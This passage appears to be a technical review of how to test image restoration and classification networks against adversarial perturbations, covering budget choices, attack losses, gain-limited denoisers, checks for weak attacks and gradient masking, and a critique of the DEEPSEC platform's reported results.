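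With an l2 ball, the attacker divides one budget among all the components and can concentrate it on those the method amplifies most. Burger and colleagues prove that a best linear method exists for this set but found no closed formula for it. (The linear denoising theorem gives one in a simpler setting, where all directions within the image subspace are alike.) Burger and colleagues introduced the cap on each component partly to obtain a formula, and they interpret the cap as a worst-case version of white noise. In single-coil MRI, the components are the recorded frequencies, so the cap resembles Buğday and colleagues' budget.

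For the same $\delta$, the cap is the larger set, as an l-infinity ball is for pixels, because it allows a total length of up to $\delta\sqrt n$ over $n$ components. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, both methods approach exact inversion of what the scanner records, so the choice of set matters most when the noise is substantial. The results cover only linear methods with one gain per component, and a network could respond differently.

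### Perturbing the noise distribution

A fixed budget for every measurement describes a disturbance of limited size, but it is less suitable when the tester's noise model is wrong, for example when it assumes Gaussian noise but the scanner's photon counts follow a Poisson distribution. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change the distribution of the measurement for each true image. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared distance the attacker moves the measurements, so some can move a long way if others move little.

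Suppose the method has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an ordinary mean squared error of $E$. They prove that the worst-case error is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{E}+L\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Earlier work usually let the attacker change the images and measurements together. The corresponding limit is

$$\left(\sqrt{E}+\sqrt{\varepsilon(1+L^2)}\right)^2.$$

The extra 1 appears because the attacker can alter the ground truth, the same fault as perturbing the true image before a scan. With $E=0.04$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, fixing the ground truth lowers the limit from 0.117 to 0.090 when $L=1$, but only from 1.45 to 1.44 when $L=10$. It therefore tightens the limit noticeably only for methods with low gain, and reconstruction from very incomplete data often needs high gain.

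The distributional set is larger than an l2 ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ around each measurement, since moving every measurement by at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ also satisfies the average budget. The first limit above holds for both, so a low value is reassuring under either model, but it can't be used to measure how much harder the distributional test is.

Training against the worst distribution makes a reconstruction method less sensitive to its measurements. In a small example from *Perturbation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization for Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), the scanner doubles two numbers, so exact inversion would multiply each by 0.5. The robust method used 0.44 and 0.45, and mixed in about 4% of the other number. In the linear experiments of the 2026 paper, the trained method discarded weak components entirely, keeping about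 as many as the data had independent dimensions. The paper also reports better robustness than ordinary training in deblurring and CT reconstruction. But the training only approximates the distributional budget, so $\varepsilon$ does not directly give the strength of the protection.

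## Choosing the loss for restoration models

An attack on a restoration model pushes the output away from a reference image, usually either the ground truth or the model's output on the clean input. The distance is usually squared error. The choices of reference and distance affect which perturbations the attack finds, and the training loss affects how much damage they do.

### Ground truth or clean output

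The model's error without an attack is $e=f(y)-x$, and the perturbation changes the output by $u=f(y+\delta)-f(y)$. The attacked output is therefore at distance $\|e+u\|_2$ from the ground truth and $\|u\|_2$ from the clean output.

The attacked output's distance from the ground truth measures the restored image's quality in the worst case. It includes the model's ordinary error, so a stable but inaccurate model scores badly. The attacked output's distance from the clean output measures only stability and is the numerator of the gain.

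Anyone who can run the model can compute the clean output, but the ground truth is available only when someone has degraded a good picture on purpose or recorded the same scene twice. *RefSR-Adv* first defines its goal as maximising the distance from the ground truth, then substitutes the clean output because a real attacker would not have the original. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that many benchmarks withhold the ground truth for their test images, so researchers cannot run attacks that need it on those images.

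Expanding the squared distance shows when the two targets agree:

$$\|e+u\|_2^2=\|e\|_2^2+2e^\top u+\|u\|_2^2.$$

The attacker cannot change $\|e\|_2^2$, so the targets differ only through the middle term. That term matters little when the clean output is accurate and the attack changes the output a lot. When the clean output is poor, the targets can lead to opposite perturbations.

Suppose a two-pixel image has true values (0.50, 0.50). The model's clean output is (0.70, 0.50), and the attacker can make it produce any of three other outputs.

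| Output | Distance from clean output | Distance from ground truth | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.50), no attack | 0 | 0.20 | 17.0 dB |
| (0.90, 0.50) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 11.0 dB |
| (0.70, 0.80) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 11.9 dB |
| (0.35, 0.50) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 19.5 dB |

An attacker who maximises the distance from the clean output picks (0.35, 0.50), which improves the picture by 2.5 dB. The most harmful choice is (0.90, 0.50), which changes the output least. If the clean output were (0.52, 0.50) and the attacker could make the same three changes, the errors would be 0.22, 0.30 and 0.33, and the attacker would choose the same perturbation with either target.

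For a model that responds linearly, testing a perturbation with both signs limits the disagreement. If $\delta$ changes the output by $u$, then $-\delta$ changes it by $-u$, and at least one of these changes has a nonnegative inner product with $e$. Trying both signs of the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the clean output therefore gives a squared error of at least $\|e\|_2^2+\|u\|_2^2$. No allowed perturbation can give a squared error above $(\|e\|_2+\|u\|_2)^2$, which is at most twice as large, so the larger of the two errors is within 3 dB of the worst case, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Networks are not linear at large budgets, but testing the opposite sign takes only one more run of the model.

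A loss that measures distance from the clean output is at its minimum when $\delta=0$, like the divergence in TRADES, so the attack needs a random starting point. *RefSR-Adv* starts from random noise inside the budget. Choi and colleagues' published update rule for super-resolution starts from the unperturbed input, so anyone reimplementing it should add a little noise first.

Some papers compute the attack loss against one reference picture and report quality against another. *RefSR-Adv* maximises the distance from the clean output but reports PSNR against the ground truth. It justifies squared error by arguing that maximising it minimises PSNR, which is true only if both use the same reference. Maximising the distance from the ground truth might have lowered the reported PSNRs further. A tester with paired data should use the ground truth to measure worst-case quality and the clean output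 to measure gain.

### What squared error misses

Squared error is the default loss because it determines PSNR and has a simple gradient. It counts every pixel equally, regardless of how a change affects the content.

In a 256 by 256 grayscale scan, changing a 10 by 10 patch by half the pixel range could add or remove a small lesion. Brightening the whole scan by 5/255 would rarely affect how anyone reads it. Both changes give a PSNR of about 34.2 dB against the original scan, so they count as equally harmful in an attack on squared error.

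A tester can remove the uniform shift from the loss by subtracting the average of $u$ from every pixel before squaring. Yan and colleagues' zero-mean constraint applies instead to the input perturbation, and the output can still change in brightness.

For local damage, the tester can restrict the loss to part of the picture. When Choi and colleagues studied how damage spreads, they perturbed one region of the input and maximised

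$$\|(1-M)\odot(f(y+\delta)-f(y))\|_2,$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the corresponding region of the output and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The same method can concentrate an attack on a number plate or a suspected tumour, if the mask keeps that region and discards the rest.

### Weighting pixels with CosPGD

Agnihotri and colleagues designed CosPGD to spread the damage over the whole picture. It follows the steps of PGD but maximises

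$$\sum_i \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(y+\delta)_i),\,\mathrm{softmax}(x_i)\big)\,L_i,$$

where $i$ runs over pixel positions and $L_i$ is the ordinary loss at position $i$. Softmax acts on the output values at each position separately. The cosine equals 1 when the output and the ground truth have the same proportions, and it falls as they diverge. Positions that are still correct therefore get the most weight.

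This weighting makes a large difference in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a category to every pixel. Cross-entropy can keep rising at pixels that are already misclassified, so plain PGD wastes some of its perturbation on them. After 100 attack steps on DeepLabV3, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 7.0% with PGD and 0.005% with CosPGD.

CosPGD's weights vary much less for photographs. Adding the same amount to all three colour channels doesn't change the softmax, so a pixel that becomes uniformly too bright keeps its full weight. If the output stays between 0 and 1, no weight can fall below about 0.67. On grayscale images every weight is exactly 1, so CosPGD becomes plain PGD.

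The GoPro deblurring results fit this calculation for two of the three networks, Restormer and Baseline. For both, CosPGD and PGD gave PSNRs within 0.05 dB of each other at every number of steps, with or without adversarial training. NAFNet showed a clear difference between the two attacks, and the table gives its PSNR in decibels at a budget of 8/255.

| NAFNet training | Attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
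|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | PGD | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 |
| ordinary | CosPGD | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |
| adversarial | PGD | 15.76 | 13.91 | 12.73 |
| adversarial | CosPGD | 17.33 | 14.68 | 12.30 |

With ordinary training, CosPGD was up to 2 dB stronger than PGD in short attacks, but the advantage nearly disappeared after 20 steps. At five steps, the choice of attack could still change how models ranked. PGD made NAFNet look about as robust as Baseline, which scored 10.15 dB, whereas CosPGD showed that NAFNet was weaker. With adversarial training, PGD was the stronger attack at 5 and 10 steps. The two attacks were about equally effective against denoisers of smartphone photographs. The evidence therefore supports using CosPGD alongside PGD for restoration, but not replacing PGD with it.

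### Perceptual and task-based losses

A perceptual loss compares features instead of pixels:

$$\|\phi(f(y+\delta))-\phi(f(y))\|_2,$$

where $\phi(\cdot)$ is the list of internal activations that a network trained on photographs produces for a picture. LPIPS is a distance of this type. Maximising it should favour changes in texture and shape over changes in brightness, as far as the features follow human vision. Because an attack can exploit errors in the features too, a tester should check the damage with human viewers or with a measure that the attack did not optimise.

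A task-based loss measures how an attack affects a decision made from the restored image. Ohayon and colleagues argue for this kind of test because an attacked output may still be a natural image that fits the input. Such an output is far from the clean output, but the error is not obvious until someone relies on it.

They tested GFPGAN, a network that restores faces. They shrank 1,000 portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise of 10/255, and had GFPGAN enlarge them to 512 by 512. The attack ran for 100 steps with an l-infinity budget of 16/255 to maximise the probability that a gender classifier assigned to "female". They evaluated the outputs with a different classifier, which reduced the risk of mistaking quirks of the first classifier for changes to the faces.

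The second classifier labelled 63.3% of GFPGAN's clean outputs and 72.2% of its attacked outputs as female, and some attacked faces had gained make-up or jewellery. Ohayon and colleagues also trained the RRDB network on the same data using only the average absolute pixel error. Under the same attack, the share of its outputs labelled female fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%. GFPGAN's sharper faces thus made the attack more effective. The test covers the restorer and the classifier together, and the classifier can be the weaker part, as in Genzel and colleagues' experiment with digits.

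The same paper describes a search for different pictures that a restorer can produce from nearly the same input. The search finds a small perturbation whose output is far from the output for the clean input, then another whose output is far from both of those outputs, and so on. With perturbed inputs at a PSNR of at least 30 dB, GFPGAN's outputs differed in hair texture and apparent gender.

### Targeted attacks

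A targeted attack minimises the distance to a picture $t$ that the attacker has chosen:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\|f(y+\delta)-t\|_2^2.$$

A targeted attack needs no ground truth. Choi and colleagues used one to change the number on a scorecard, and Buğday and colleagues used a similar attack to add a false line to MRI scans. A targeted attack is useful when the tester knows which mistake would matter, such as a wrong digit or a missing lesion.

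The tester must also define a successful attack. An output can be closer to the target than to the original in squared error without showing the intended detail, so Choi and colleagues asked 20 observers what they saw. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a different target might have been easier to reach. The tester should therefore try several targets and report how many attacks succeeded.

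### Training for sharpness

The clearest evidence that the training loss affects robustness comes from ESRGAN and RRDB, which have the same architecture but scored 9.57 and 14.59 dB, respectively, under attack on BSD100. The squared change in ESRGAN's output was therefore about three times as large. ESRGAN was also trained to fool a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real photographs. This encourages sharp texture.

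Choi and colleagues also fed ESRGAN and RRDB perturbations computed for six other super-resolution networks. The PSNR was 15 to 19 dB for ESRGAN and 22 to 30 dB for RRDB, and ESRGAN's was lower every time, by 7 to 11 dB. Because these perturbations were not fitted to either network, ESRGAN's greater sensitivity does not depend on how well the attack optimised its loss.

*RefSR-Adv* makes the same comparison for four networks that use a reference image. Each network has one version trained only on pixel error and one trained on a full loss, which adds a perceptual loss and a loss from a second network like ESRGAN's. The table shows how much quality each version lost on CUFED5 at a budget of 8/255.

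| Network | PSNR lost, full loss | PSNR lost, pixel loss | SSIM lost, full loss | SSIM lost, pixel loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 3.56 dB | 3.44 dB | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| MASA | 4.96 dB | 2.80 dB | 0.145 | 0.059 |
| DATSR | 10.64 dB | 10.14 dB | 0.360 | 0.287 |
| SSMTF | 9.25 dB | 9.46 dB | 0.281 | 0.226 |

The training loss made a large difference to PSNR only for MASA, and the pixel-trained SSMTF lost slightly more PSNR than the version trained with the full loss. All four networks did worse in SSIM when trained with the full loss. The network mattered more than the training loss in both measures, so the gap between ESRGAN and RRDB is probably larger than is typical.

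### The perception-robustness trade-off

Ohayon and colleagues proved that a deterministic restorer, which always gives the same output for the same input, needs a high Lipschitz constant to produce natural, faithful outputs.

Let the true value $x$ be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let the measurement be $y=x+z$ with noise of the same size. There are several ways to estimate $x$:

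- The most accurate estimate is $y/2$, with a gain of 0.5. Its outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.71, so they stay too close to the average, much as a blurry picture does.
- The estimate $y/\sqrt2$ has a gain of 0.71, and its outputs have exactly the right distribution. But the noise that it removes has a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 1, so the outputs do not fit their inputs as the true values do.
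- Among measurements close to a given $y$, the true values scatter around $y/2$ with a standard deviation of 0.71. A function with one output per input can imitate this only by swinging through the whole range within every narrow interval of inputs. The better the imitation, the steeper the swings.

Adding fresh normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to $y/2$ avoids the problem. It reproduces the true scatter exactly, and the gain is still 0.5 for any fixed draw of the noise.

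Ohayon and colleagues trained small networks on this one-number problem with a loss that rewarded realistic pairs of outputs and inputs. They also added a penalty for output changes caused by random input noise, similar to the stability term in Yan and colleagues' hybrid training. Lowering the penalty made the pairs more realistic and the outputs more erratic.

They then compared 14 networks for fourfold super-resolution under three kinds of degradation. They attacked each network at only 1/255 to keep the perturbed inputs realistic, and averaged the gain over the test images. To measure realism, they compared the statistics of real and restored patches, each paired with its low-resolution version. Networks with more realistic outputs had higher gain under all three degradations.

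This comparison is weaker evidence than the proof because the networks differ in structure and training data as well as in realism, and the main plots omit networks far from the trend (an appendix includes them). The theorem is a good reason to expect a tradeoff when sharpening a deterministic restorer, but a designer cannot use it to tell whether a measured gain of 5 was avoidable.

### Limiting the gain instead of fixing a budget

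An attack at 8/255 gives a result for that budget. A proved upper limit $L$ on the gain covers every budget at once:

$$\|f(y+\delta)-x\|_2\le\|f(y)-x\|_2+L\|\delta\|_2.$$

Suppose a denoiser has $L=1$ and reaches 32.74 dB on an image, which corresponds to an RMS error of 5.9/255. A perturbation with an RMS change of 5/255 can raise this error to at most 10.9/255, so the PSNR stays above 27.4 dB. The tester can repeat the calculation for any budget without running an attack. A limit of 1 suits denoising better than deblurring, which needs higher gain to recover detail.

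Shukla and Nair built their denoiser from 30 layers with controlled gain. Each layer starts from the current image $x$ (here an intermediate result, not the ground truth) and the noisy image $y$:

1. Mix the two images as $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha y$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number between 0 and 1.
2. Split the result into coarse and fine patterns with a wavelet transform, and shrink the fine ones.
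3. Apply a convolution whose gain is at most $1/(1-\alpha+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive constant.

The mixing step multiplies any change in $x$ by $1-\alpha$, which more than cancels the gain of the convolution. The published conclusion that the whole network has a gain below 1 rests on a proof that holds $y$ fixed, but an attacker who perturbs the noisy image changes $y$ in every layer. If the first layer also receives the noisy image as $x$, the mixing step returns that image unchanged, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the convolution may then nearly double a change in the image's coarse patterns. The proof therefore does not establish the limit for perturbations of the noisy image, and the calculation for $L=1$ is not a guarantee for this denoiser.

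Shukla and Nair measured low sensitivity under gradient attacks, which is still encouraging. But sensitivity here means distance from the clean output, so their result does not show which denoiser gives the best picture under attack. The table gives the PSNR on colour photographs from CBSD68 without an attack.

| Denoiser | Noise 15/255 | Noise 25/255 | Noise 50/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN with every layer's gain capped at 1 | 24.84 | 22.54 | 19.76 |
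| D-DRS, an earlier gain-limited design | 30.07 | 27.51 | 24.11 |
| Shukla and Nair | 32.74 | 29.78 | 25.61 |
| DnCNN | 33.63 | 30.72 | 26.52 |
| Restormer | 33.85 | 30.90 | 26.65 |

How much PSNR a denoiser loses depends heavily on how the designer limits its gain. Capping the gain of each DnCNN layer separately left the output barely better than the noisy input, which has a PSNR of 24.6 dB at a noise level of 15/255. Shukla and Nair's design scored about 1 dB lower than Restormer.

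Low gain can even improve quality when a method applies the denoiser repeatedly. Plug-and-play restoration alternates between fitting the measurement and denoising the result, so a denoiser with high gain can amplify its own errors with each round. In one test of twofold super-resolution, Shukla and Nair's denoiser reached 25.61 dB, compared with 25.36 dB for DnCNN and 24.51 dB for Restormer.

*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) reduces the gain of flow-matching face restorers. Such a model learns a velocity for every pixel and moves a starting image step by step towards a clean face. The Flow-from-Y version starts from the degraded photograph plus a little noise, while the conditional version starts from pure noise and takes the degraded photograph as input at every step.

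If the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of $\rho$ with respect to the moving image, the gain of Flow-from-Y is at most $e^\rho$. The conditional version's gain is at most $(\rho_c/\rho)(e^\rho-1)$, where $\rho_c$ is the velocity's Lipschitz constant with respect to the photograph. Hotegni and colleagues restrict the network's layers and add a training penalty whenever a short attack finds a velocity gain above 12. A constant of 12 everywhere would allow a total gain of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, so the formulas do not guarantee stability here. Hotegni and colleagues say that their method gives no global guarantee.

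They tested the models on 3,000 faces with an RMS budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. They used the same random noise for the clean and attacked runs so that ordinary variation between runs would not count as sensitivity to the attack. FID compares the statistics of restored and real faces, and lower values are better.

| Model | Mean gain | Mean of worst 5% | Largest gain | PSNR, no attack | FID |
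|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 3.01 | 5.66 | 7.53 | 24.99 dB | 46.2 |
| Flow-from-Y | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 25.78 dB | 37.1 |
| Flow-from-Y, gain-controlled | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 25.48 dB | 40.8 |
| Conditional | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 25.73 dB | 40.2 |
| Conditional, gain-controlled | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 23.41 dB | 57.0 |

For Flow-from-Y, the controls reduced the largest gain by a third, and the outputs lost 0.3 dB. For the conditional model, the controls lowered the largest gain but slightly raised the mean gain, and the outputs lost 2.3 dB and much of their realism. The controls also cut the average LPIPS change between this model's clean and attacked outputs by 43%, so the perceptual measure improved while the mean gain got worse.

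Most of the benefit for Flow-from-Y came from the restricted layers, which alone lowered the mean gain from 0.525 to 0.486. Adding only the penalty to the original network raised the mean gain to 0.559. PMRF, an existing flow model with neither control, matched the controlled Flow-from-Y's mean gain of 0.47 and had a better FID of 35.8, but the gain in its worst 5% of cases averaged 1.46.

The ordinary conditional model produced more realistic outputs than GFPGAN and had less than a tenth of its mean gain. This fits the one-number calculation, in which a random restorer avoids the trade-off. But randomness alone is not enough, since ELIR, another flow model that starts from a noisy image, had a mean gain of 12.8 and an FID of 39.9.

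All of these gains are probably well below the true worst case, because the attack estimated a direction by comparing outputs for random changes to the input instead of using the models' gradients. It used 40 queries in total for an image of 786,432 pixel values. A gain below 1 in this test therefore doesn't show that the model never amplifies a perturbation, and a gradient attack could change the ranking.

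## Checking that the chosen budget and loss were tested properly

A high score under attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues wrote a guide with checks that can expose a weak attack, but they warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn several of these checks into automatic tests. They note that 13 defences published after the guide still had faulty evaluations.

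### Sweeping the budget

A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a perturbation allowed at 4/255 is still allowed at 8/255. As the budget grows, robust accuracy therefore cannot rise and a restoration model's worst-case error cannot fall. If measured accuracy rises or measured error falls, the attack at the larger budget missed perturbations that the smaller budget already allowed.

For a classifier, the curve must also fall to chance accuracy as the budget grows. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so each is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey image. The classifier then gives the same answer for all of them, which is right for only 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. A reported accuracy of 30% at this budget would prove that the attack had failed.

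An l2 budget of $0.5\sqrt d$, or 27.7 on CIFAR-10, is enough to turn any image into the grey picture. Carlini and colleagues give a tighter limit for MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9.

Pintor and colleagues also run the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Adversarial examples certainly exist in that case, because the attacker can turn the input into an image of any class. If the attack still fails, it is probably stuck in a flat region of the loss, and the tester should try another loss.

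A restoration model has no chance level, but its error should grow with the budget if nothing else changes. Yan and colleagues lowered the Gaussian noise as they raised the budget, to keep the total noise constant. At a total of 15/255, the PSNR fell by 1.3 dB between budgets of 3/255 and 5/255 but by only 0.6 dB between 5/255 and 7/255. The weaker Gaussian noise may explain part of the smaller second drop, so keeping that noise fixed would better isolate the effect of the budget.

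### Random noise, more steps and new starting points

Random noise within the budget is a valid attack, so a gradient attack should do at least as much harm. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them causes an error that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs fixing.

The random noise used for comparison must be as large as the adversarial perturbation. Moving each pixel value randomly by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ uses the whole l-infinity budget, while uniform noise between these limits has an RMS of only $0.58\varepsilon$. Yan and colleagues' attack on denoisers did far more harm than random noise of equal energy, so it passed this check.

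The next check is that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack noticeably more successful. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, according to Carlini and colleagues, though some models have needed a million. They also point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step count is not a realistic limit on the attacker.

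Pintor and colleagues use a single run to check whether an attack has converged. They record the best loss found so far after every step, and treat the attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

An attack can also stop at a poor local maximum, so the tester should repeat it from at least ten random starting points and keep the most damaging result for each image. The code must also keep the most damaging perturbation within each run. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last perturbation instead. With such an attack, an image misclassified at step 30 but classified correctly at step 50, the final step, would be counted as robust.

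### Gradient-free attacks and gradient masking

A gradient attack uses more information about the model than a gradient-free one, so it should find more errors. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, is one gradient-free option. Another, called NES, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points:

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q\frac{J(x+\sigma u_i)-J(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i,$$

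where $J$ is the attack loss and each $u_i$ is a random direction. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in the appendix for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, use $q=100$ and $\sigma=0.001$, so each step requires 200 evaluations of the model.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average may not reveal that the gradient-free attack succeeds on some images where the gradient attacks fail. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks.

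Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing the network with discontinuous activations described earlier. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, with Square Attack accounting for more than ten points of the drop. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.4%, so the AutoAttack figure was more than twice the true robust accuracy.

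The usual cause of such a result is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them. The gradients may be zero or undefined because the model contains a step such as rounding, or because of numerical error. They may also be too noisy to follow because the model uses randomness or because training has made the loss surface very uneven.

Pintor and colleagues look for both problems on a few images before running the full attack. They check whether the gradient is zero, then measure the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001. If the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, they treat the gradients as unreliable.

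The remedy depends on the cause. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, no gradient gets through, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can run the rounding step normally but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This works well when the step's output is close to its input. If the model is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the randomness first and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

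An attack that leaves out a difficult step of the defence does not properly test the full defence. Pintor and colleagues cite an evaluation that computed perturbations without the defence's JPEG compression, so they might not have worked once the compression was restored.

Restoration models can mask gradients too. If the code clips the output to between 0 and 1, any output value outside this range has a gradient of zero, so the attack loss should use the output before clipping.

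Another check is to attack the model with perturbations computed for other models, which should do less damage than those computed for the model itself. Choi and colleagues' super-resolution results pass this check. For all eight networks, the network's own perturbations gave an average PSNR 5.6 to 8.0 dB lower than the most damaging perturbations computed for another network. Their attack was therefore following useful gradients, but it still left most of its budget unused.

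### Attacks that leave their budget unused

When Choi and colleagues attacked EDSR with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the RMS change in the input was about 2.2/255. The mean squared change was therefore about 7% of the maximum that the budget allowed.

The step size causes this. The attack takes 50 steps, each one fiftieth of the budget, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. Each step in the opposite direction cancels an earlier one. An RMS change of 2.2/255 equals a net movement of about 14 steps, such as 32 steps one way and 18 the other.

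Reversals are common because the sign step moves every pixel value by the same amount, even where the slope is close to zero and a small change elsewhere in the image can flip its sign. Clipping cancels other steps, since a white pixel cannot become brighter or a black one darker.

In an attack with $T$ steps of size $s$, a pixel value moves $Ts$ if every step has the same sign, but its RMS movement is only about $s\sqrt T$ if the signs are random. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, uses Choi and colleagues' rule with ten steps to attack classifiers that predict gold-price movements from chart images. Dong and colleagues mostly use larger steps. The table ignores clipping.

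| Attack | Steps | Step size | Movement if signs agree | RMS if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 50 | $\varepsilon/50$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.14\varepsilon$ |
| Ma | 10 | $\varepsilon/10$ | $\varepsilon$ | $0.32\varepsilon$ |
| Dong and colleagues | 20 | $0.15\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $0.67\varepsilon$ |

With a step size of $\varepsilon/T$, adding steps can weaken the attack. Going from 50 to 100 steps halves the step size, and if the signs of the steps are random, the RMS change falls by 29%. A tester who doubles the steps to check convergence should therefore keep the step size fixed.

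A step size of $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$ avoids the problem, because even random signs then produce an RMS movement of about $\varepsilon$ before clipping. With 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, each step is 1.1/255 instead of 0.16/255. Large steps can overshoot near the maximum, so it helps to shrink them later in the run, as AutoAttack's version of PGD does.

A perturbation can reach the budget at one value while its RMS is less than a quarter of the budget, so checking that the largest pixel change equals the budget is not enough. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and with random signs the largest change is typically more than four times the RMS.

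An l2 attack can also use less than its full budget. Yan and colleagues' attack adds a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, so it may not reach the edge of the ball in five steps if the gradient is small. It also clips the pixel values after adjusting the perturbation's length, which can shorten the perturbation.

An attack can be right to leave some of its budget unused, because the loss may peak inside the ball. The tester can check this by enlarging the final perturbation to the limit or rerunning the attack with larger steps. If the damage increases, the original result understated the worst case. Papers should report both the RMS change the attack made and the maximum it was allowed.

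### Reporting errors that make papers incomparable

Two papers can give the same budget and still run different tests, for several reasons:

- The pixel scale may differ, as it may have done in the tests of LIIF, which stores values from −1 to 1.
- The budget may apply after normalisation, which subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each value and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma=0.25$, a budget of 8/255 on the normalised values allows a change of only 2/255 in the image. Ma avoids this by dividing the budget by $\sigma$ and changing the clipping range to run from $(0-\mu)/\sigma$ to $(1-\mu)/\sigma$.
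- The perturbation may not survive being saved. Ma's smallest budget is 0.25/255, and rounding to an 8-bit file would remove such a change completely.
- Image resolution may differ. Croce and colleagues let ImageNet models resize and crop pictures in their own way, then apply 4/255 to the result. They acknowledge that the attacks are then not fully comparable. The problem is worse in l2, where the meaning of a budget depends on the number of pixels.
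- A paper may not make clear whether a number is an l2 length or an RMS change. For a 256 by 256 grayscale image, an RMS change of 5/255 is 256 times larger than an l2 length of 5/255. Yan and colleagues' budget of 5/255 is an RMS change, so it gives an l2 length of 0.98 on their 50 by 50 training patches but 5.02 on a 256 by 256 image.
- Notation for noise can mislead. Yan and colleagues write the noise level where the variance of a Gaussian usually goes. Someone who read 10/255 as a variance would add noise with a standard deviation of about 50/255.
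- The training and test budgets may differ. Yan and colleagues trained at 5/255 but also tested at 3/255 and 7/255. They also give the weight in their training loss as 1 in one section and as "unchanged" at 2 in another, so it is unclear which value produced which result.

### The DEEPSEC platform

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) found many of these faults in DEEPSEC's published results.

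On MNIST, an l-infinity attack succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2, although a larger budget should make it succeed at least as often. At 0.6, the attacker can move any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to replace the image with a low-contrast copy of any other. The CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 were also about three and six times the usual 8/255.

Some of DEEPSEC's attacks were far too weak. Its FGSM fooled an MNIST network on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version fooled it on 66%. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's code 16 times, the average was 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before the difference meant much, yet DEEPSEC gave no error bars.

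Ling and colleagues also computed the perturbations on undefended networks and tested them on the defended ones. This measures how well attacks transfer, not how well a defence resists an attacker who knows about it. They averaged the results over attacks and norms, although a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

One comparison ranked two attacks in the wrong order because it calculated their success rates on different sets of images. Both attacks push the network towards the category it assigns the lowest probability, one in a single step and the other in many. The single-step attack appeared stronger, with a success rate of 39% against 16.3%. But its rate covered only 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, while the multi-step attack's rate covered all 1,000. The single-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the multi-step attack on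 about 163.

Croce et al. and Dong et al. repeat some of these criticisms, but they cite Carlini and do not retest DEEPSEC. Several faults can be confirmed without a new experiment because the excessive budgets and the falling success rate appear in DEEPSEC's own tables. For their own benchmark, Dong et al. used the defenders' original code and already-trained networks, and plotted accuracy over a range of budgets.

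### Two worked specifications

The table gives complete settings for two common tests. All budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, before any normalisation.

| | CIFAR-10 classifier | Grayscale denoiser, 256 by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | l-infinity | l2, with zero-mean perturbations |
| Budget | 8/255 | RMS 5/255, an l2 length of 5.02 |
| Reason | comparison with published results | one fifth of the highest noise level in training, 25/255 |
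| Input | unmodified test image | ground truth plus Gaussian noise of 20/255 |
| Loss | AutoAttack's own losses, including cross-entropy and targeted DLR | squared error against the ground truth |
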